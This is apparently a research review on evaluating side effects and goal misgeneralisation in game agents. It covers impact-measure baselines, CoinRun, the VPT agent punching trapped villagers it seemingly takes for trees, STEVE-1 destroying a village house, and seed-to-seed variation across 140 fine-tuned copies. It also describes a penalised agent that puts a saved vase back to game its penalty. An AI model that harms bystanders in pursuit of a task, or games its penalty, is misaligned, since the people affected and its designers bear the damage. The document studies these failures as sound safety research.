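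SafeLife, an environment from 2019, tests for side effects in a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells on a grid live, die and spread by simple rules, and agents earn points for tasks such as creating or removing certain patterns. A separate score compares the board an agent leaves behind with how the board would have developed without the agent. Agents trained only for points did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects.

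Minecraft has too many states for anyone to calculate these measures exactly. An evaluator would have to choose a short list of things to track, such as doors, animals, villagers and the contents of chests, and decide which of them a player could restore. These choices require some of the judgement that the measures were meant to avoid, but the list can cover much more than whether the player harmed the village.

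### Compared with what?

Each of these measures needs a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues consider three and show that a poor choice can produce unwanted behaviour in an agent trained on the penalty.

The **starting state** is the simplest baseline, but using it means blaming the agent for everything that changes. In one of their examples, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent trained with this penalty takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person eats it. In Minecraft's hard mode, zombies can break doors, and an evaluator using this baseline would blame the agent for those doors too.

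The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing for the whole run. With this baseline, the agent is no longer blamed for the sushi and the zombies. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty.

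The **stepwise inaction baseline** compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by undoing a good deed later. To catch delayed effects, the evaluator also has to simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more. For example, an agent that leaves a door open at dusk does no immediate damage, but a zombie may walk in that night. Krakovna and colleagues found that, in their small test worlds, this baseline avoided the bad incentives when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility.

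A clone that never trains on the penalty has no reason to steal sushi or put vases back, so the simpler inaction baseline may be good enough for measuring it. With the stepwise version, simulating one minute of inaction after each of the 6,000 steps in a five-minute run would take 100 hours of game time, though an evaluator could limit this to the steps just before a flagged event. Two Minecraft runs also differ by chance, so the evaluator should repeat the inaction run several times to see how much the village changes by itself.

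### People as the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues mention that the baseline could follow a policy other than inaction. For an agent that copies people, the natural alternative is what a person would have done in the same situation. Using that baseline can reverse the judgement of whether a side-behaviour does harm.

Suppose that zombies break 2 doors in 100 village runs when the agent does nothing. In the same number of runs, people who play as they like break 30 doors, and people who are trying to build a house without harming the village break 5. A clone with the same building task breaks 32. Another agent stands still throughout.

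| Baseline | Extra doors broken by the clone | Extra doors broken by the idle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 30 | 0 |
| People who play as they like | 2 | −28 |
| People with the same task and prohibition | 27 | −3 |

The clone seems to do little more damage than ordinary players, because it has copied their habits accurately, but the villagers still lose 30 doors. Comparing the clone with players can help establish whether the training data explain the damage, but it can't show that the damage is acceptable.

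The inaction baseline measures the damage, but it also counts the new house as a change, because nobody would have built it without the agent. In Krakovna and colleagues' method, the reward for the task offsets this part of the penalty. A clone has no such reward, so the evaluator has to separate the changes the task requires from the rest. One way is to compare the clone's runs with those of people given the same task and prohibition. The people also build a house, so the changes it requires appear in both sets of runs and largely cancel out.

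The BASALT recordings contain 85 hours of people building village houses and 89 hours of people building pens, all of whom were told not to harm the village. An evaluator could have judges mark the damage in a sample of these recordings and in the agent's runs, without telling them which is which. If the agent does more damage than the people did, the extra damage is hard to justify as necessary for the task. If it does less, the evaluator should check whether it built anything, since an agent may do little damage simply because it does little.

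## What do staged situations and a look inside the network reveal?

A count of attacks on villagers doesn't show why an agent attacked them. To find out, a researcher can stage a scene in which the possible reasons would lead to different actions. Usually, the researcher separates the object the agent should respond to from something that nearly always accompanied it in training, and sees which of the two the agent follows. Researchers can also look inside the network, which in principle could reveal a side-behaviour before anyone thinks of a scene that would trigger it.

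### Moving the coin

The best-known test of this kind is CoinRun, whose agent learned from reward rather than from people. Getting the coin and running right earned the same reward in every training level, so only moving the coin could show which one the agent had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the coin was moved, the agents from all ten training runs, which used different random choices, kept running right.

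An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would reach an invisible coin. Agents missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

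The coin also stood beside a tall wall, so the agent might have been heading for walls. Further experiments favoured the "run right" explanation, but researchers could test the wall explanation only because they had thought of it.

In another test, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to measure this hoarding. In its test levels the agent can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests it gives keys too much priority.

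A scene can also contain a difference that its designers didn't notice. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 runs. This suggested that it went by colour rather than shape, but it may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time.

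Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the line and the gem, simplified the maze and trained 100 new agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Images store red, green and blue values separately, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line from either value. They think that agents relying on red chose the gem because a green line contains no red, while agents relying on green mostly chose the line. In a later version with a black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the gem, so the colour values explain much of the behaviour but not all of it.

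### The villager under the leaves

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar confusion in VPT. They used a version with 250 million weights that OpenAI had further trained by reward to make a diamond pickaxe, over more than 230,000 hours of game time. At the start of a run, this agent goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and begins crafting.

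The team knew that vision networks often recognise objects by misleading features, and a villager in brown clothes looks a little like a tree trunk. They first looked for villagers standing under leaves in a village. The agent sometimes attacked these villagers, but they quickly ran away and it stopped attacking. The team then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, leaving leaves and logs overhead, and put four invisible blocks around the villager so it couldn't move.

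The agent went for the villager most of the time and punched it to death in roughly 30% of episodes. Killing a villager took about 20 punches, and the invisible blocks gave the agent time to finish an attack that a free villager would have escaped. The blocks may also have made the villager look more like a tree by keeping it still.

Some details suggest that the agent was trying to chop wood. In one recording, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above. In another, it opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after attacking a tree, although the inventory was empty. However, players sometimes hit villagers too, so the agent could have copied a habit of attacking them. Jucys and colleagues don't report how often it attacked a trapped villager with no leaves overhead. A few more scenes would help to separate the two explanations:

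| Scene | If the agent takes the villager for a tree | If the agent tends to attack villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped brown villager, leaves overhead | Attacks | Attacks |
| Trapped brown villager, no leaves | Seldom attacks | Attacks |
| Trapped villager in another colour, leaves overhead | Attacks less | Attacks |
| Brown pillar that isn't wood, leaves overhead | Attacks | Seldom attacks |

Jucys and colleagues call the attack a case of goal misgeneralisation. That fits if the agent's goal has become "hit brown upright things under leaves". But the agent may still be seeking logs, as its designers intended, and have misidentified the villager, which would make the attack an error of perception. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in this scene. The agent got no wood from the villager, so one test would be to let it attack several in a row. An agent that is seeking wood and can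 learn within a run should stop after a few failures. If it doesn't stop, the result is less informative, because VPT's memory covers only the last 6.4 seconds and it may not connect the failures.

### Runs that start the same and end differently

VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so it can behave differently in identical scenes. When Jucys and colleagues placed one villager under leaves to the left and another to the right, the agent went to each side in about half of roughly 100 runs. In several runs it ran past both villagers towards real trees, and once it turned round and went away.

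Single runs can therefore mislead. In one test, the team gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earned 20 times as much reward as chopping the tree. The agent chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

In another test, the team gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to find trees. The team then tried to record this on video and needed over 500 episodes before it happened again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs and carried on with its task. Anyone who stopped after the first run might have reported a habit of throwing away logs. Without that run, a tester could have done 300 others and would probably not have seen it at all. For this reason, the team describe these tests as anecdotes.

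### Was it imitation?

The villager scene is contrived. Players sometimes trap villagers to trade with them, but rarely under a tree. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how often VPT would kill villagers in ordinary play, where the researchers saw villagers escape.

The scene also doesn't show that imitation caused the attacks, because the agent had learned from reward as well. Reward training made it very likely to attack trees, often with a probability above 99.99% when one is directly in front of it. The agent might have learned to confuse villagers slightly with trunks from the human videos, and reward training might then have strengthened that confusion until it led to deadly attacks. Or the confusion might have arisen only during reward training.

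Anyone could test this by putting the released foundation model, which learned only by imitation, in the same scene. It collects fewer logs, so it may attack fewer villagers simply because it attacks fewer trees. The tester should therefore also run it with a real tree in the same place and compare

attacks on the villager ÷ attacks on the real tree

for the two agents. If the ratios are similar, imitation was enough to produce the confusion, and reward training mainly increased how often the agent acted on it.

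STEVE-1, the version of VPT that follows instructions, made a related mistake. When Jucys and colleagues told it to "chop trees" near a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. They say it was easy to get the agent to do this, but they give no success rate. Village houses contain wood, so the agent may have generalised from trees to anything wooden. Unlike the villager scene, this one needs no invisible blocks, because a house stays in place. It doesn't isolate the effect of imitation either, because Lifshitz and colleagues built STEVE-1 from a version of VPT that had also been trained with rewards.

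### The same training, 140 times

Jucys and colleagues compare their position to that of a biology laboratory with a single rat. They expected that retraining VPT with different random choices could change how it treated the villager. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes 140 fine-tuned copies of VPT that make this testable. The copies all went through STEVE-1's training procedure with the same settings and differed only in the randomness of training. The release also includes more than 1,000 checkpoints, which are versions saved during training.

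The copies were similarly capable on familiar tasks, but in one setting, one copy killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. A developer who tested only task performance would have had no reason to expect this difference.

This gap is stronger evidence of real differences between copies if each copy played many episodes. Suppose all 140 copies had the same true rate of 20%, and each played 20 episodes. By chance alone, one or two copies would be expected to kill nobody, and one or two to kill villagers in at least 45% of episodes. With 100 episodes each, chance would almost never produce a copy below 5% or above 40%. The most extreme pair in a large group is also a poor guide to how much two typical copies differ.

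Very small changes could cause these differences. In some pairs of training runs, the only initial difference was the least significant bit of one weight, which changes a number in the common 32-bit format by about one part in ten million. The resulting agents differed nearly as much as agents whose initial weights and data order both varied.

Such a small change can matter because each training update depends on the current weights, so a slight difference in one update makes the next differ a little more. If a difference of one part in ten million doubled every 100 updates, it would be as large as the weight itself after about 2,300 updates. Once two networks differ enough, they may learn different ways of doing the same job, such as recognising a tree mainly by its trunk or mainly by its leaves. Both ways work in training, so the difference shows only when someone changes the scene, for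 example by replacing the trunk with a villager.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found something similar in their mazes, using agents trained by reward. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 levels per pair. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Its preference was probably real because each measurement came from 1,000 levels, even though searching so many measurements was likely to turn up some oddities. If one copy in 512 has a particular habit, a developer who trains 140 copies has a 76% chance of producing none with it.

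### What can a test of one copy show?

Anyone about to release an agent should test that particular agent, and more runs will give a more precise estimate of how it behaves. But those runs provide little evidence about how an agent retrained with the same data and settings would behave.

To learn about the training method, it is better to spread the runs over several copies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the copies' true kill rates, μ their average, m the number of copies and n the number of runs per copy. The standard error of the estimated average is then

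√(σ²/m + (μ(1 − μ) − σ²)/(mn)).

Suppose μ is 20%, σ is 12 percentage points, and there is time for 1,000 runs. If one copy does them all, the standard error is about 12 points, nearly all of it because that copy may be unusual. If 20 copies do 50 runs each, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

This also affects tests of what causes a side-behaviour. A researcher who removes village footage from the training data and retrains may see killings fall by 15 points, but in our example, two copies trained on the same data would typically differ by about 17 points. With ten copies trained on each dataset, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 5 points, so a real fall of 15 points would be fairly clear. The retraining test proposed earlier for VPT's village raids would therefore also need several copies.

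A developer can also use the variation by fine-tuning several copies and keeping the one that kills the fewest villagers. The developer should then test that copy in new runs, because its low score was probably partly luck, and in different scenes, because a copy that spares villagers under leaves may have some other odd habit.

### Looking inside VPT

VPT's network first converts each frame into numbers and then combines the last 128 frames with a mechanism called attention. The part that combines the frames has four layers of 16 attention heads. Each head decides how much to take from each frame, using the formula

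weight of frame i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ exp(q · k_j), summed over the frames j.

q is a list of numbers representing the kind of frame the head gives weight to at the current step, and k_i is a list representing frame i. (The formula leaves out a scaling factor.) If three frames had scores q · k of 2, 0 and 0, the first would get about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. The head then adds up information from the frames in these proportions.

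Jucys and colleagues plotted these weights while the agent worked towards a diamond pickaxe. The heads attended most to the last three or four frames and to a few key frames further back, such as one where a block had just broken or a message about a new pickaxe had appeared. They suggest that these key frames help the agent recognise which stage of the task it has reached. This may be how it completes a task lasting several minutes with so little memory.

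Some heads had recognisable roles. The team write "head 0.9" for head 9 in layer 0.

- Head 0.9 attends to the previous frame, except when the inventory is opening or closing.
- Head 1.2 mostly attends to every fourth frame, even if the agent sees the same image 1,000 times in a row.
- Head 2.2 switches to the current frame when the agent looks up, for example to chop logs overhead.
- Head 3.3 shows a distinct pattern when the agent is about to place and open a crafting table.

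*MultiSTEVE-1s* reports that several known VPT heads kept their roles after fine-tuning, although the strength of their attention to the same meaningful frame varied substantially between copies and checkpoints. A researcher who knows what a head does in VPT may therefore be able to find its counterpart in a fine-tuned copy, but would still have to measure how much it contributes there.

An attention plot shows where a head takes information from, but researchers have to change something to learn whether that information affects what the agent does. When the team erased the agent's memory at every step, the agent barely managed to run to a tree, slowly chopped one log, and never crafted anything. In another test, the team filled the agent's whole memory with red by replacing 128 frames with plain red while it was chopping a tree. Once normal images returned, the probability of attacking went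 back to nearly 100% within a few frames, while the probabilities for camera movement took much longer to recover. At least in this recording, the sight of the tree was enough to restart the attack, so the agent wasn't just repeating its previous action.

### Switching off one number at a time

The most detailed search used a 15-second recording of the agent attacking the villager and then the logs above it. Each of the 64 heads produces 128 numbers, so each frame has

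128 × 16 × 4 = 8,192

outputs. For every frame, the team set one output to zero, recorded how the action probabilities changed, restored it and moved on to the next. Over 300 frames, this comes to nearly 2.5 million separate changes. In the first layer, head 0.9 had the largest effect on the probability of attacking in the frame they show. Earlier researchers had identified the same head by replacing each head's output with its average, but doing so did not make the agent worse at its task.

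Changing a single output made a meaningful difference only when the agent was uncertain. When the probability of attacking was near 0% or 100%, none of the 8,192 changes had much effect.

Part of the explanation is simple mathematics. The network's internal scores determine the odds of attacking, and a probability near 0% or 100% hardly responds to a moderate change in the odds. Suppose switching off an output lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1:

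| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 points | −0.62 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | −0.02 points | −0.0002 |

In both rows the output has the same effect on the odds, but only the first row shows a noticeable change in probability.

Jucys and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because they found almost the same pattern with log probabilities. But as the last column shows, log probabilities also barely change near 100%. They are more sensitive near 0%, where the team did see some effects that had been invisible before. We would expect both results if the odds were changing all along. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would show whether the outputs matter less when the agent is certain.

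The team also changed only one output at a time. If several outputs each signal that there is a tree ahead, switching off any one of them will have little effect. So the test could miss the part of the network that confuses villagers with trees, even if that part is essential to the attack.

### An attack threshold

The agent was less certain about the villager than about real trees, so in a preliminary experiment Jucys and colleagues let it attack only when the probability of attacking was at least 99%. It stopped punching the air as it ran around, and it left the villager alone. It still chopped a tree, made a wooden pickaxe and picked its crafting table back up, but then it got stuck trying to dig down through grass and could no longer complete its task.

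The threshold can prevent digging because a block breaks only after several attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks with a probability of 98% at each step will usually dig successfully, with an occasional interruption. With the threshold applied, it would never attack. Preventing attacks that have a probability between 50% and 99% removes many that the task needs, along with those on villagers.

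The threshold also protects villagers only when the agent's probability of attacking is below it. A copy that gave attacking a 99.5% probability would go ahead. Since the copies in *MultiSTEVE-1s* differ so much in how often they kill, a threshold that works for one may fail for another. A developer could lower the threshold until the agent can dig again, then check whether the villager is still safe. If no threshold allows digging and keeps the villager safe, the probability of attacking doesn't separate villagers from useful targets well enough.

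Jucys and colleagues also tried to change the agent's behaviour from inside. They recorded the activity of one part of the network, h, when the agent faced a tree and when it faced an empty field, and added the difference while the agent played:

h + 3(h_tree − h_field).

The agent then kept punching at thin air and lost some of its earlier abilities. When they subtracted the difference instead, the agent didn't hit a tree right in front of it, so the difference does affect attacking. But an agent that can't hit trees is no more useful than one stuck in the grass, and the team don't report using the method to protect a villager while keeping the agent able to chop wood.

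A fair comparison of such fixes has to account for how much each one reduces the agent's ability. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, compares changes to the network at equal task success. For VPT, a researcher could adjust each fix until the agent collects, say, 90% of its usual logs, and then compare how many villagers it kills under each fix.

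### Newer work on agents that see

Recent studies have applied similar methods, mostly to agents other than game agents cloned from people. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, examined four agents that follow written directions through buildings, such as "stop by the window". They blurred parts of the image and measured how far the agent's planned route changed. At 200 decision points, they also marked by hand the parts of the image that mattered for the next move.

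Depending on the agent, 42% to 55% of the most sensitive 10% of the image lay inside the marked areas. This figure needs a baseline because the marked areas covered a fair part of each image. For the most sensitive half of the image, the share was 34% to 40%, and we would expect no higher share from randomly chosen pixels. The agents therefore seem to favour relevant details, but only moderately. Makowski and colleagues conclude instead that the agents are about as sensitive to irrelevant details as to relevant ones, perhaps because of misleading patterns in their training data.

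This method could help with VPT. If blurring the leaves above a villager reduced the probability of attack more than blurring the villager did, the leaves would be the more important cue. Jucys and colleagues have weaker evidence of this kind from saliency maps, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel. From a distance, the agent seemed to respond more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk. When it faced both a real tree and the villager under leaves, it responded slightly more to the real tree.

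In two studies, researchers looked for goals inside the networks of small reward-trained agents. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers had little success redirecting it by finding and changing its internal representation of intermediate goals, but they did find small groups of weights that determined which rewards it pursued. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a maze-solving agent that didn't use a separate part of its network for each target and tended to reuse the same learned patterns as it switched between them. If agents trained on human play also lack a separate place for each goal, a goal like "attack villagers" may be hard to find and remove.

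### Has looking inside revealed anything new?

So far, none of these studies of VPT and its copies seems to have found a side-behaviour by looking inside the network before someone saw it in play. Jucys and colleagues found the attack on the villager by building a scene based on how vision networks tend to go wrong. They found the attack on the house by giving STEVE-1 an instruction near a village. Researchers also found the differences between the copies in *MultiSTEVE-1s* by watching what the copies did to villagers. In each case, the internal evidence helps to describe or explain the agent afterwards. Even the attack threshold needs only the agent's action probabilities, not the attention heads.

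Internal evidence could still help researchers choose which scenes to stage. Because VPT appears to rely on leaves, they could put other things under them, such as a horse or another player in brown armour. If the agent attacked the horse, the internal evidence would have led them to a side-behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

The 140 copies allow a stricter test. Without letting the copies play, a researcher could measure how closely each one's internal response to a villager under leaves matches its response to a real tree. They could use half of the copies to work out how this similarity relates to killing, then predict the kill rates of the other half. If the predictions were accurate, a developer could screen each new copy with a few images before running any episodes. Otherwise, the developer would still have to place every copy in front of a villager and count how often it kills.
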